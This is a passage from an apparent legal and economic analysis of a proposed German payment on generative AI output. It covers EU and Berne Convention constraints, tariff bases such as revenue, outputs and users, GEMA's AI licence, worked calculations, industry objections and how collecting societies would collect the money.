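Senftleben thinks national lawmakers are free to require payment for AI output within the general framework of EU copyright law, because the EU has passed rules on mining works for data but none on such payment. German constitutional law may not be the main obstacle either. Spindler's *Rechtsprobleme und wirtschaftliche Vertretbarkeit einer Kulturflatrate* (2014), a legal opinion for the Green group in the Bundestag, found that a flat charge on broadband connections could be constitutional. But that charge would have paid for a wider freedom to download and share works, so it too rested on uses that copyright covers.

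EU law leaves less room than Senftleben suggests. Under recital 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, member states should not provide compensation for uses under its text and data mining exceptions. The stated reason is that research causes little harm, so lawyers can argue over whether the recital also covers commercial mining. A payment for training would be subject to this dispute. An output payment might avoid it, but AI companies could reply that a payment reserved for people who allow free training is really a payment for training.

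Whether the output payment counts as copyright could also affect whether Germany can impose it on providers based in other member states. The EU's 2000 e-commerce directive generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the member state where the provider is based, but exempts copyright. In Google Ireland (C-376/22, 2023), the Court of Justice held that other states may not impose general, abstract obligations on such services. If a court decided that the payment was not copyright because the output used no protected work, a provider based in Dublin could try to rely on Google Ireland against a German statute.

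On 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice decided a challenge by Meta to Italian rules on payments to press publishers. Digital Watch's *CJEU backs fair remuneration for press publishers* reports that states may let publishers claim fair remuneration when they authorise online services to use their publications. The ruling gives national lawmakers some freedom, but it concerns payment for permission to use a publication. Under the German proposal, a provider would owe money even if the output used no identifiable publication.

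The second case, Streamz (C-663/24), is closer to the German proposal. Belgium gave authors and performers claims to remuneration from upload platforms and streaming services, and Google, Spotify, Meta, Streamz and others challenged parts of the law. According to the Court of Justice's notice *Hearing*, the Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether the measures comply with EU copyright law and respect companies' freedom to run a business and to offer services across borders. The Court of Justice scheduled the hearing for 6 and 7 July 2026.

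The companies challenging Belgium's creator-pay law argue that it makes them pay far more than the EU intended, while Belgium and six other governments defend it as a fairer deal for creators, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Spotify and Sony fight Belgium’s creator-pay law*. The European Copyright Society sides with Belgium on the main point, arguing in *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration* that the law may secure fair pay by giving creators a claim they can neither give up nor transfer. A ruling against Belgium would make it risky for Germany alone to introduce a payment on AI output, while a ruling in Belgium's favour would help but not settle the matter, because streaming services undoubtedly use the works they stream, which is less clear for AI output.

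EU legislation would remove most of these doubts. The EU can harmonise copyright under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market, and EU lawmakers can amend earlier directives. Providers would also face one legal claim instead of up to 27. So the government had good reason to take the idea to the Commission first, although it could use the years of waiting to prepare a German statute in case the Commission declines.

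### Would foreign authors share in the money?

Much of the text on the internet is in English, so the rules for foreign authors could determine where a large part of the money goes. Germany could not reserve the money for Germans. EU law forbids discrimination against citizens of other member states, and the Court of Justice applied this to copyright in 1993, in a case brought by the singer Phil Collins.

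Article 5(1) of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, sets the main rule for authors from outside the EU. Each member country must give foreign authors the same rights in their works as it gives its own authors, including rights it creates later. If Germany or the EU made the output payment a right of authors in their works, American novelists would therefore probably qualify on the same terms as German ones, even if the United States offered German novelists nothing comparable.

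Lawmakers could try to avoid this by choosing Senftleben's first foundation. A payment for the common stock of culture, which belongs to a community and not to individual authors, is arguably not a right in particular works, so the Berne rule might not apply. But moving the payment further from copyright would weaken their answer to a provider in Dublin.

The treaties that protect performers and record labels, by contrast, generally require equal treatment only for the rights those treaties list, and payment for AI output is not one of them. Germany might therefore have to pay an American songwriter but be free to exclude the American singer who recorded the song.

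RAAP (C-265/19, 2020) shows that even this freedom has limits. Irish bars and other businesses paid for playing recorded music, but Irish law denied many performers from outside the European Economic Area a share, so the record producers kept the money. RAAP, a collecting society for performers, objected. The Court of Justice held that Ireland could not exclude these performers, because the EU directive on equitable remuneration contains no such exclusion. Only EU lawmakers may introduce one, and they must do so clearly and respect the fundamental right to property.

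The Court reasoned similarly about copyright in applied art in Kwantum v Vitra (C-227/23, 2024), a dispute over a chair by the American designers Charles and Ray Eames. It held that member states could not decide on their own to apply a reciprocity rule to such works, even though the Berne Convention provides for one.

Neither ruling would apply directly to a new German claim in a field that the EU has not harmonised. If the EU introduced the payment, however, its lawmakers would have to state in the directive which foreign performers and labels to exclude, because otherwise all of them would probably be entitled to it.

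The Berne Convention may also limit what authors can be required to do to qualify for payment. Under Article 5(2), countries may not make the enjoyment or exercise of foreign authors' rights depend on formalities, such as registration. Paying only authors who have expressly released their works for training could therefore be challenged from abroad. Including everyone who has not opted out would avoid that objection but extend the claim to millions of authors abroad.

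## How could the amount owed be set?

Before anyone could calculate the output payment for a year's use of an AI system, lawmakers would need to decide who owes it, which output counts, what to measure and what rate to apply. As far as dpa's report shows, the government has decided only who should pay.

### Provider or deployer

The government wants the provider to pay. There are few large providers, and they keep accounts of what they earn from customers in Germany. But a provider doesn't know what happens to the output. The bakery's jingle may run on the radio for a year or be deleted after ten seconds.

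The deployer does know, which is an argument for Staats's proposal to charge deployers a percentage of the turnover they make with the output. That would work for a company that sells AI-generated background music, because all its turnover comes from output, but not for the bakery, which cannot tell how much of its bread sales come from the jingle. Lawmakers could instead base the charge on what the bakery spends on the music generator, but 5 percent of a ten-dollar monthly subscription is 50 cents, less than it costs to send an invoice.

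Senftleben would charge providers and possibly users. In a workable version, the provider might normally pay. The deployer would pay only when no provider earns anything from the use, for example when an advertising agency runs a free model on its own computers.

### Which output competes with human works?

Even how competition would affect the calculation is unclear. The government's condition, as tagesschau words it, could mean that a provider pays only for the competing items. It could also mean that a provider pays for everything its system produces if any of it competes, which would cost the provider of a general chatbot far more.

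If only competing items count, someone has to identify them. Senftleben's test is whether copyright would protect the item if a person had made it. The table shows the test's result for five kinds of output, alongside the likely effect on paid work. These are estimates because German courts decide such cases individually.

| Output | Protected if a person had made it? | Does it replace paid work? |
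|---|---|---|
| Song for a bakery's advertisement | Almost always | Yes, a composer's commission |
| Advertising text | A full page usually, a short slogan often not | Yes, in both cases |
| Computer code | Usually, apart from trivial snippets | Often |
| Summary | Usually, if it is more than a few bare facts | For a news article, often; for the minutes of a meeting, rarely |
| Private birthday poem | Almost always | Rarely |

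The test works well for the song. It misses the slogan, although agencies pay copywriters well for even a three-word slogan, and it includes the birthday poem, which at most replaces a greetings card. Staats would exempt the poem because its use is private. A provider could not easily apply that exemption, because it would have to guess from the request whether the poem was for private or commercial use.

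Whether code counts has the largest effect on the amount owed. EU law protects computer programs as literary works, so Senftleben's test, read literally, covers them, even though he writes about literary and artistic content. A company that sells its chatbot mainly to programmers would then owe money on most of its income. None of the four large German collecting societies was set up for programmers, so the money would probably go to other people, which is a good reason to exclude code expressly.

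Another difficulty is output that a person has helped to shape. Welp (2026), in *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio*, cites a February 2026 ruling by the Munich Local Court on when a user's prompts make the result the user's own work. The user's creative influence has to concern the design of the specific work. Welp, who is GEMA's general counsel, concludes that general prompts are probably not enough, but that prompting does not rule out copyright protection.

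A songwriter who gives Suno detailed instructions and then reworks the result may be the author of the song. GEMA registers such a song entirely in her name, with no deduction for the part Suno generated. The song would earn royalties like any other, and Suno might still owe an output payment for the draft. Exempting the draft would require examining her prompts, which is hardly practical for one song, let alone for the three million new works registered with GEMA in 2025.

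Classifying services would be easier than classifying individual items. GEMA already does this in its own licences, treating services that generate new music as competitors, but not tools that analyse or transcribe existing music. De la Durantaye mentions medical diagnostic software as another application that does not compete with rights holders. Lawmakers could exempt whole groups of services like these and charge pure music generators on all their output. General chatbots would still be hard to classify and would need an estimated percentage, since the same subscription covers poems, spreadsheets and recipes.

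### Revenue, outputs, users or surveys

**Revenue in the territory** is the basis de la Durantaye chose. Providers have to record it anyway, and the payment rises and falls with what they can afford. But revenue is a poor measure of the harm to authors, because AI output is cheap. Suppose a composer would have charged 1,000 euros for a jingle. At Suno's subscription prices, the company earns about two cents from the song that replaces it, so composers as a group would receive no more than that even if Suno handed over all of its revenue.

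**The number of outputs** is a closer measure of the competition that the government wants to charge for. Senftleben notes that providers might owe considerable sums for the volume of their systems' output, depending on the tariff. But it is hard to define one output. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, and the user may keep neither. A limerick and a 300-page novel are both one text. A tariff would need different prices for different lengths and types of work, and perhaps a discount for drafts that nobody downloads.

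**The number of users** is easier to count. A charge of one euro a year for each user would resemble the levy on phones, which is the same however much the owner copies. It would also cover free services. But the charge would be the same for someone who asks for one recipe a month as for an agency that produces 200 advertisements a day. A company might also share one account among many employees.

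**Surveys of use** could supply the percentage for general chatbots, though they cannot produce a sum by themselves. They might work better here than they do for the levy, because a provider's systems process every request, so nobody has to rely on people's guesses. An independent body could classify a random sample of those requests, with names removed, and estimate how many led to songs, stories or pictures. That estimate would not measure the requests' value, because one film script may be worth more to a customer than a thousand short answers.

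Revenue is probably the best main basis for the amount owed, with a survey to estimate the competing share and a minimum payment for services that earn little. GEMA's licence already combines a share of revenue with a minimum.

### GEMA's licence: the nearest existing price

GEMA has offered a licence for generative AI since September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* sets out the terms and describes the licence as the first of its kind from any collecting society in the world. The licence has one component for AI providers and another for people who use the generated music.

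A provider pays 30 percent of the net income from its model or system. GEMA's examples of this income are subscription fees and other revenue from the output, so "net income" probably means revenue after tax and similar deductions, not profit. This matters because an AI company that spends more than it earns has no profit to share. On a Suno subscription of ten dollars a month, 30 percent would be three dollars, or 0.6 cents for each of the 500 songs.

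A provider that earns little or nothing still owes a minimum royalty, which depends on how much output its system produces. GEMA calls such a minimum common practice but gives no amount in its outline of the licence.

The licence covers both training and output, but GEMA ties it to the generation of output and applies it to every provider in the German market, wherever the training took place. In its AI charter, GEMA (2024) adds that the same should hold for training on synthetic (machine-made) data, because such data also derives from human works. If such data were exempt, a developer could train one model on real songs, have it generate a million new ones and train a second model only on those.

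The other component covers later uses, such as playing AI-generated music in a shop or on a streaming platform. GEMA wants rights holders to receive at least as much as they would for music made entirely by people, so a café could not save money by switching to AI music. Welp also wants to apply the "GEMA presumption" here, a rule from court decisions that treats music as protected and part of GEMA's repertoire unless the user shows otherwise.

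#### Has anyone taken it?

GEMA has publicly named a customer only for a different product. In July 2026 it launched PLAI by GEMA, a data set of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, with the rights needed for training. GEMA announced that the first customer was Klangio, a Karlsruhe company whose software turns recordings into sheet music. The law firm SZA (2026), which advised Klangio on the contract, confirms this, but neither GEMA nor SZA gives a price. Even a published price would be of little use for valuing output that competes with the works used in training, because the product is for tools whose output does not.

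GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno did not respond to repeated requests to take the generative licence. In *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, an interview published by ZEVEDI, a German centre for research on digitalisation, Welp says that the two sides discussed a settlement in court, but that Suno insisted it needed no licence. Neither GEMA's announcement of the judgment nor its overview of its AI licences names a provider that has accepted the 30 percent.

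The 30 percent figure is therefore an asking price. In the smartphone dispute, the collecting societies received between about a sixth and a half of what they had asked for. The same reduction would bring 30 percent down to between 5 and 15 percent. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single dispute and the phone levy had a different legal basis.

The Suno case could produce better evidence. German courts can calculate damages from the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. If the Munich court uses this method for the four songs on which it awarded damages, it may have to say whether GEMA's rate is reasonable.

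Recent American contracts between music companies and AI providers are another possible comparison. Welp reports that they provide for payment at three stages: training, generating output and using the output afterwards. But he describes them as "walled gardens", in which users are supposed to keep the generated music on the provider's platform. A bakery, for example, could not put such a song on the radio. The contracts also cover rights in recordings and in singers' voices, which GEMA does not manage. A percentage from one of these contracts would therefore not carry over directly to a German tariff.

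GEMA's rate also cannot simply apply to every society. If GEMA, GVL, VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst each asked for 30 percent of the same chatbot's income, the total would be 120 percent. A general chatbot needs a single rate covering all types of work.

### Who sets the rate, and by what standard?

Staats would leave the amount to the societies under the usual tariff procedure, with framework agreements where they can reach them, but he would like lawmakers to set at least the criteria. Lawmakers could instead write the rate into the law, as they did for the levy in 1985. A fixed rate would bring in money sooner, but choosing one now would be hard because the services may look different in five years. Lawmakers could also start with a provisional rate and let a negotiated one replace it.

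Criteria would help only if they specified what the payment is for. The levy's criteria do not define what a copy is worth, and the parties have argued about that for years. For AI output, lawmakers could define the payment as a share of the value that providers earn or as compensation for the income that authors lose, and these can lead to very different sums.

Schwarzkopp reports that the government aims for a fair share of the value, which suggests a percentage of revenue. The societies could also start collecting a percentage before anyone had settled how many commissions composers had lost.

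Compensation for losses would need an estimate of those losses, and GEMA has one for music. Welp says that GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM surveyed their members in January 2024 and received about 10,000 usable answers. From these, they expected AI music to reduce income by 27 percent in 2028, or several hundred million euros a year.

A survey of members is a weak basis for a rate because it records what composers and publishers expect, not measured sales. They had good reason to worry in early 2024, and they would benefit from a high estimate. A better study would compare prices and commissions over time in fields with a lot of AI output, such as advertising music, and fields with little, such as live concerts. It would still have to separate the effect of AI from changes in fashion and the economy.

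Even a perfect estimate of the loss might not give a usable rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that composers lose 300 million euros a year and music generators earn 100 million in Germany. Full compensation would take three times the generators' revenue. This problem arises whenever a new product is much cheaper than what it replaces. The payment can give authors a share of the new market, but it probably cannot make up for a large loss of existing income.

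### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider earns 500 million euros a year from customers in Germany. A survey attributes 40 percent of this to output that competes with human works, and the tariff sets a rate of 5 percent:

500 million × 0.40 × 0.05 = 10 million euros

The provider therefore owes 10 million euros, or 2 percent of its German revenue. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

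| Assumption | Calculation (millions of euros) | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 × 40% × 5% | €10 million |
| Only half the revenue counts as German | 250 × 40% × 5% | €5 million |
| Competing share of 10 percent, for example without code | 500 × 10% × 5% | €2.5 million |
| All revenue counts | 500 × 100% × 5% | €25 million |
| Rate of 1 percent | 500 × 40% × 1% | €2 million |
| GEMA's rate of 30 percent | 500 × 40% × 30% | €60 million |
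| GEMA's rate on all revenue | 500 × 100% × 30% | €150 million |

The formula multiplies its factors, so halving any one of them halves the payment, and errors in several factors compound. With a competing share of 10 percent and a rate of 1 percent, the provider would owe 500,000 euros. If all revenue counted and GEMA's rate applied, it would owe 300 times as much. The definition of competing output may therefore matter as much to a provider as the rate, though the rate will probably attract more attention.

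Other bases can produce the same 10 million euros. If the provider's system generates two billion competing items a year for German users, a charge of half a cent per item would raise that amount, as would a charge of one euro for each of ten million users. But the results diverge when the business changes. If the provider doubles its output by giving more away, while its revenue, number of users and competing share stay the same, it owes 20 million euros under the charge per item and still 10 million under the other two.

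### Free services, office software and open models

A percentage of revenue brings in almost nothing from a free service. Suppose a second provider also produces two billion competing items for German users, but its only German revenue is 2 million euros from advertising. At the rates in the example, it would owe 40,000 euros. A minimum of a tenth of a cent per item, along the lines of GEMA's licence, would raise this to 2 million euros, all of its German revenue. The first provider would owe the same amount as before, because it already owes more than the minimum.

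The minimum may be fair if a rich company gives its service away to win customers, but it would ruin a small company. Lawmakers could apply it only above a certain volume, or exempt a provider that shows it has no other business that profits from the free service.

In office software, the AI assistant is only part of what customers pay for. If a company sells the same package for 12 euros a month without the assistant and 15 euros with it, the natural approach is to count only the three-euro difference. At a competing share of 40 percent and a rate of 5 percent, the company would then owe 6 cents per customer per month, compared with 30 cents if the whole price counted.

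If the company withdrew the cheaper version, there would be no price difference to measure. A tariff could instead use the price of a comparable assistant that other companies sell separately. The competing share would also need a separate estimate, because people who use an assistant inside a word processor or email program presumably ask for fewer songs and more routine correspondence.

Open models leave a gap because anyone can download and run them, often without paying or contacting the developer, so there is no revenue to charge and nobody counts the output. A company that runs an open model for paying customers could owe the payment like any other provider. An advertising agency that runs one for itself could owe it as a deployer, though a collecting society would have trouble finding out that the agency uses the model. Private users would owe nothing.

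A charge modelled on the private-copying levy would apply to the powerful graphics cards that people need to run large models at home. People who buy these cards to play games would also pay it, and the EU Court of Justice's case law on the levy shows how easily such a charge faces legal problems when buyers use a product mainly for something else.

De la Durantaye would deliberately accept part of this gap, because she wants to encourage open foundation models and argues that they do not directly replace human works. A charge on the revenue of finished services fits that aim. A low rate also gives customers less reason to use the gap. In the worked example, the payment is 2 percent of revenue, and few customers would set up their own model to avoid a price increase of that size, but more would if the payment were 30 percent of all revenue.

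### Objections on cost and innovation

eco, an association of the internet industry with about 1,000 member companies, opposes a statutory payment. In eco's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), it answered questions from a working group of the federal and state governments. It wrote nine months before the government's proposal and was responding to a different idea, a broad copyright exception for AI combined with a claim to payment. Most of its objections would apply to an output payment as well.

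eco expects compulsory schemes to cause high administrative costs. It also considers it practically impossible to set a sum for each use of billions of unregistered works. A flat payment on revenue avoids that problem because nobody has to price a single work. As for the cost of collection, ZPÜ spends only about 4 percent of its levy income on running the system. But that figure leaves out what manufacturers spend on reports and lawyers. An output payment would bring new disputes over the competing share, and those could be expensive for years.

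eco also argues that official tariffs often fail to reflect the market value of creative work, and it points to voluntary agreements between media companies and AI providers as a better method. De la Durantaye's answer is that only large rights holders currently benefit from such agreements. There is a deeper problem with eco's argument, too. Output that copies no protected work needs no licence, so its market price is zero however much it harms composers. eco would presumably reply that zero is the right price for lawful competition. This is a disagreement about whether the payment should exist at all, and better market data will not settle it.

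On innovation, eco warns that additional burdens would hit start-ups hardest and could drive AI development abroad. Welp thinks the threat is exaggerated. He expects Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to adapt to European rules because no AI company will give up hundreds of millions of users there. This is plausible for companies of that size, although Welp speaks for an organisation that wants them to pay, and his argument does not address the concern about start-ups.

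A percentage rate helps start-ups somewhat. The formula in the worked example gives a payment of 20,000 euros on revenue of one million euros. But the cost of surveys and reports does not shrink in proportion to revenue, so a small provider might spend as much on calculating the payment as on the payment itself. Exempting providers below a certain revenue would solve most of this problem and cost authors little. eco also complains that different national systems would make cross-border business harder, which is a good argument for an EU-wide rule.

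In its comments on the DIW Econ study, Bitkom took a position similar to eco's, but it was addressing training and did not discuss a charge on output.

### Would anyone pay twice?

eco does not raise the objection of double payment. It comes from de la Durantaye, who according to Staats argued in 2025 that authors would be paid twice if they received both a training licence fee and an output payment. Staats disagrees, since he would charge different parties for different uses. GEMA's position is similar. Welp rejects the idea that a single payment for training should settle the matter, because the system goes on earning money from its output.

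The government's proposal largely avoids paying the same rights holder twice, because those who negotiate their own licences would get no share of the common payment. But the provider could still pay twice. Suppose the provider in the worked example has already spent 4 million euros on training licences for its German business. It would owe 6 million euros if it could deduct that amount, but otherwise the full 10 million, even though some of its output draws on works it has already paid for.

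Under de la Durantaye's own model, licence income would reduce only what a licensed publisher receives, not what the provider owes. Letting providers deduct licence fees from what they owe would be fairer to those that license their material, and it would remove a reason not to license. The deduction should have a limit, because otherwise a provider could sign a large contract with a single record label, deduct the fee and leave nothing for everyone else.

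Businesses that use AI might also pay more than once. In March 2025, Staats described in *Update KI* a licence that VG Wort was preparing with its American counterpart CCC for the use of AI inside companies. It does not cover providers of public services such as ChatGPT. An insurance company with this licence would also owe an output payment under Staats's model. Under the government's model, it would pay indirectly through its provider's prices. The licence covers the company's use of protected texts with AI, so the two payments are for different things, but the company may still see this as paying twice.

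Double charging can also happen within the supply chain. Suppose a songwriting app earns 100 euros from its customers and pays 60 euros to the company whose model it rents. If both owe 5 percent of their revenue, the societies receive 5 euros from the app and 3 from the model company, a total of 8 euros for the same songs. If the app may first deduct the 60 euros from its revenue, it owes 2 euros, and the total falls to 5. Value added tax prevents the same kind of double charge by letting businesses deduct the tax they have paid to their suppliers.

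## How could the money be collected from AI providers?

A collecting society cannot invoice an AI provider until it knows how much the provider earned in Germany and how much of its output competed with human works. Only the provider has that information. The government wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, but Cornelißen mentions no rules for declaring or checking revenue.

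### What would a provider report?

Under a tariff based on revenue, the most important figure providers would have to report is their income from customers in Germany. They already sort customers by country, because value added tax on an online service depends on where the customer is. They would also have to report how many people in Germany use the free version, which other companies build products on the model, and, if a minimum payment depends on it, how much output the free version generates.

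An accountant can certify the revenue, as auditors already do with phone importers' sales figures. The competing share is harder to check because someone has to read a sample of real requests, some of which will contain business secrets or a user's medical history.

Deutscher Kulturrat (2026) reports that the experts behind the DIW Econ study want independent checks on the usage data that publishers and producers collect, and name collecting societies as possible inspectors. That could work when a society checks a publisher's figures on behalf of an author. With AI output, however, the society would be checking the figures behind its own invoice, and it would gain from a high competing share. The arbitration board could instead appoint an independent examiner, much as it can commission a survey for the private-copying levy.

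### Powers over device makers

| Power | Device companies today | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Importers report each month what they bring into Germany (section 54e of the Copyright Act) | A duty to report revenue and output |
| Information on request | Companies disclose the type and number of devices sold (section 54f) | A right to ask for the same AI data |
| Penalty | Double the normal rate for missing, incomplete or wrong information | A similar penalty and a power to estimate |
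| Inspection | Societies may visit copy shops, but not manufacturers (section 54g) | Access to records for an independent examiner |
| Security during disputes | The arbitration board can order it (section 107 of the VGG) | An extension of section 107 |

The societies could not use any of these powers against an AI provider without new legislation. German courts can derive a duty to give information from the general principle of good faith, but a society might spend years in court finding out how far that duty goes. The existing rules on tariffs, framework agreements and arbitration would need less change if lawmakers put the new claim in the Copyright Act.

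The justice ministry is reviewing the VGG, the act on collecting societies, and one of the gaps under discussion would affect AI. Section 41 requires users to provide information about works they have licensed and about claims against upload platforms. In its *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026), VG Wort asks lawmakers to extend this duty to all statutory claims. That might not be enough for AI, because section 41 concerns the use of particular works and it may be impossible to identify any work used in a generated jingle, so a rule for AI would have to refer to revenue and output.

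The double rate also has a weakness, because a society cannot calculate the amount owed if a provider does not report its revenue. Lawmakers could let the society estimate that revenue, as tax offices do with people who file no return. The provider would then have to prove that the figure was lower.

Strong powers matter because checks are rare. ZPÜ, the joint levy office, spent 255,000 euros on checks in 2025, according to its annual report, far less than it spent on lawyers and courts. It therefore probably relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

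### Security while the parties argue

A café that disputes GEMA's price has an incentive to deposit the disputed part, because without a licence it would have to turn the music off. An AI provider that owed a statutory payment would not have that incentive, since it could keep generating songs even if it hadn't paid.

Device makers are in the same position, which is why section 107 lets the arbitration board order them to provide security. VG Wort complains that in practice a society must first ask how many devices the company has sold, and that by the time it gets an answer, the security can no longer protect the claim quickly.

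Bitkom's *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026) calls section 107 constitutionally very problematic and wants lawmakers to abolish it, or at least limit it to cases with a concrete risk of insolvency or failed enforcement. The narrower version would suit AI quite well, because it would cover a start-up that is running out of money and a foreign provider with no assets in the EU, but not Google.

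The technology association Bitkom also criticises the deposits that users make for licences. In a dispute, users must usually deposit or pay the full published tariff, even though the final price is often much lower. Bitkom says many users avoid this by agreeing to a flat, non-refundable interim payment. A high opening demand therefore brings the collecting society more money during the dispute and gives it a reason to prolong the case.

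The deposits could be large for AI providers. The provider in the worked example would owe 60 million euros at GEMA's licence rate and 10 million at a rate of 5 percent. If it had to deposit the higher amount and a court later decided on the lower one, it would have been unable to use 50 million euros for the whole dispute. Bitkom proposes letting the board reduce a deposit to a reasonable level based on the likely outcome, which makes sense for a tariff with no history.

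Its demand for interest at nine percentage points above the base rate is harder to justify. VG Wort earned roughly 2 percent on its bank balances in 2025, so if it lost a case, other authors would have to cover the difference.

### Who would send the bill?

Germany has 14 collecting societies. The newest, VHG, represents makers of computer games and has been operating since September 2025, according to its *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Konsultation zur Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026). Most of these societies could have claims against the provider of a general chatbot. If each society sent its own bill, the provider would have to report the same revenue several times and argue with every society about its share.

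Separate claims would also weaken the societies' legal position. Under section 49 of the VGG, the law presumes for certain statutory claims that a society acts for all rights holders, and the society must protect the payer if anyone else later demands money. This would help an AI provider that could face claims from millions of people who have put text or pictures online. But where several societies are entitled to a claim, the presumption applies only if they assert it together. Lawmakers would also have to add the output payment to the claims that section 49 covers.

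A joint office is therefore the better choice within Germany. The societies already run several, including ZPÜ for the private-copying levy and others for library lending and photocopying in schools. The idea also has support among payers. Bitkom, their industry association, wants joint tariffs to be compulsory wherever a use requires rights from more than one society.

An AI office should have a manager independent of both the text and music societies, since they would probably disagree about how to divide a chatbot's payment between them. Currently, GEMA manages ZPÜ, although its economic share is only about 27 percent, and ZPÜ spent 5.9 million euros on services from GEMA and its subsidiaries in 2025. VG Wort manages the library and school offices.

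The societies chose a different arrangement for their unpaid claims against upload platforms. GEMA's subsidiary CESARights collects for the other societies, according to VG Wort's transparency report for 2025, *Bericht über die prüferische Durchsicht*. The lack of payments is probably due more to the platforms' resistance than to this arrangement, but some of the same companies would owe the AI payment.

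### Paying across borders

A French novelist can receive money for the use of her books in Germany without joining VG Wort. Under a reciprocal agreement, VG Wort can pay her share to a French society, which then pays her. The 2014 EU directive on collective management bars a society in such an agreement from discriminating against the other society's rights holders, and lets it deduct only its management fees unless the other society agrees to further deductions.

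The directive also normally requires a society to pay its partner within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money. The partner then has six months to pay the rights holders. If VG Wort collected an AI payment in January 2030, the novelist might not receive her share until March 2032, even if both societies met these deadlines. The societies can take longer if they have trouble identifying who is entitled to the money.

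VG Wort received 16.6 million euros from societies abroad in 2025. About 11.3 million came from other EU countries and 4.0 million from Switzerland, while the United States, Canada, Asia and Oceania together sent only around half a million. GEMA reports 90 million euros for the use of its members' music abroad. Channels for collecting money from abroad therefore exist, but the societies would have to extend their agreements to AI output, and some countries may have no society that could claim the remuneration for every type of work.

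### A payment due in 27 countries

An EU-wide payment would need common rules on which output counts and where its use takes place. Otherwise two countries could charge for the same song. The provider would also have to divide its revenue by country. Even if only four societies in each of the 27 member states billed separately, the provider would have to deal with 108 societies. One joint office per country would reduce that to 27 offices.

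A provider could report to only one national office, which would send the other countries their shares. Value added tax already works this way for online companies. A company can register in a single member state and file one return listing its sales throughout the EU, and the tax authorities pass the money on.

A single collecting body for the EU would go further, with one tariff and one set of accounts. But lawmakers would have to create it, decide who supervises it and persuade the national societies to give up a new source of income. Music has come closest to this, because the 2014 directive has rules for licensing online music in several countries at once, and GEMA already works with the British and Swedish music societies through a joint company, ICE. The directive has no equivalent rules for texts or pictures. A reporting point shared by the national offices would achieve most of the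 savings with much less disruption.

### Providers outside the EU

When a phone manufacturer is in China, the societies can charge the company that imports the phones into Germany. AI services have no importer, because a customer in Munich can subscribe directly to a service in San Francisco, and the provider may have no office or bank account in Europe.

This is less of a problem with the largest companies, because several American providers sell to Europeans through Irish subsidiaries and courts throughout the EU enforce each other's judgments. For the rest, the EU's AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. That representative is not liable for copyright payments, but lawmakers could require a similar one that is liable for the output payment.

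They could also require app stores that handle a foreign provider's subscriptions to withhold the payment if the provider ignores its bills. This would be powerful, but it would miss customers who pay on the provider's own website.

### Services inside other companies' products

Many people use a model without dealing with its developer, for example through a songwriting app or an office program. The app company knows what its customers pay, while the developer knows which companies rent its model. If both had to report, a collecting society could compare their reports and find app companies that had declared nothing.

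The levy has a similar rule. Dealers can avoid liability by reporting what they bought and from whom. An AI law could require the app company to pay unless its supplier had already paid.

Charging only the developer would be simpler but would bring in less. For the songwriting app that spends 60 of its 100 euros on renting a model, it would bring in 3 euros instead of 5. Collecting the missing 2 euros from a very small app would not be worth the work of sending another bill, so a revenue threshold would make sense.

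Staats's plan to charge businesses that use AI would cause the most work here. VG Wort already objects that even small levy claims against importers and copy shops must start at the Munich Higher Regional Court instead of a local court. If lawmakers copied that rule, a claim for a few euros against a bakery that used AI to make a jingle could also have to start there.

### What collection costs

| Organisation | Income in 2025 | Costs | Published cost rate |
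|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA | €1,337.7 million | About €189 million | 14.1% |
| VG Wort | €150.6 million | €13.4 million | 9.0% of domestic income |
| ZPÜ | €199.1 million | €8.2 million | 4.1% |

To calculate its published cost rate, VG Wort adds depreciation to its operating costs and subtracts reimbursements, which leaves 12.1 million euros. The rate rose from 8.1 percent in 2024, mainly because income fell. GEMA's cost rate fell from 14.9 to 14.1 percent.

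ZPÜ looks cheapest because it does the easiest part of the work, collecting from companies and passing the money to nine societies, which then have to find the authors. However, ZPÜ billed its members 8.2 million euros for collection, and they may already include those bills in their own costs, so adding its rate to a society's could count some costs twice.

Out of a payment of 10 million euros, about 9.1 million would be left for rights holders at VG Wort's cost rate and about 8.6 million at GEMA's. Collecting from a few dozen AI providers should cost less per euro than collecting from cafés across Germany, but these average rates also include the cost of distributing the money, which could be higher for AI.

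The societies' software could also cause delays. VG Wort began replacing its internal system in 2014 and does not expect to finish before mid-2028. A new payment with its own rules would require further changes to that system.

### Delay and money held back

The arbitration board is supposed to propose a settlement within a year. VG Wort says the board has missed this deadline in important cases, sometimes by a very wide margin. After a year, parties can go to court without waiting for the proposal, but this doesn't help much because judges give the board's proposal considerable weight. Both VG Wort and Bitkom want a second chamber, which suggests that the problem is real.

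A claim can take years to collect even when the state is the debtor, as with digital course materials at universities. The board made a proposal in September 2025, but both sides rejected it. They have since negotiated an agreement that would cover the years from 2017 onwards, if the finance ministers approve it. VG Wort would receive the money between 2027 and 2030, so some authors would wait at least ten years.

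Disputes among rights holders also stop payments. VG Wort currently pays nothing to editors of collected works because of a lawsuit an academic author brought in 2019. Its domestic income from the retransmission of broadcasts fell from 7.9 to 5.7 million euros in 2025. VG Wort attributes the fall to the money held back during the patent office's review.

Large reserves do not always indicate such disputes. VG Wort had set aside 215.7 million euros for distribution at the end of 2025, more than a year's income, but much of this was held for the next payout. It paid rights holders 158.1 million euros that year.

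ZPÜ had set aside 139.2 million euros for distribution, though manufacturers and importers had not yet paid most of it. It had also written down 26.7 million euros of its claims against manufacturers as doubtful. It had reserved another 13.6 million euros for refunds to companies, mainly because business devices carry a lower rate than consumer devices. An AI payment with refunds for excluded uses would need a similar reserve, and authors would have to wait to be paid until the society knew how much of the money it could keep.

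### Supervision and transparency

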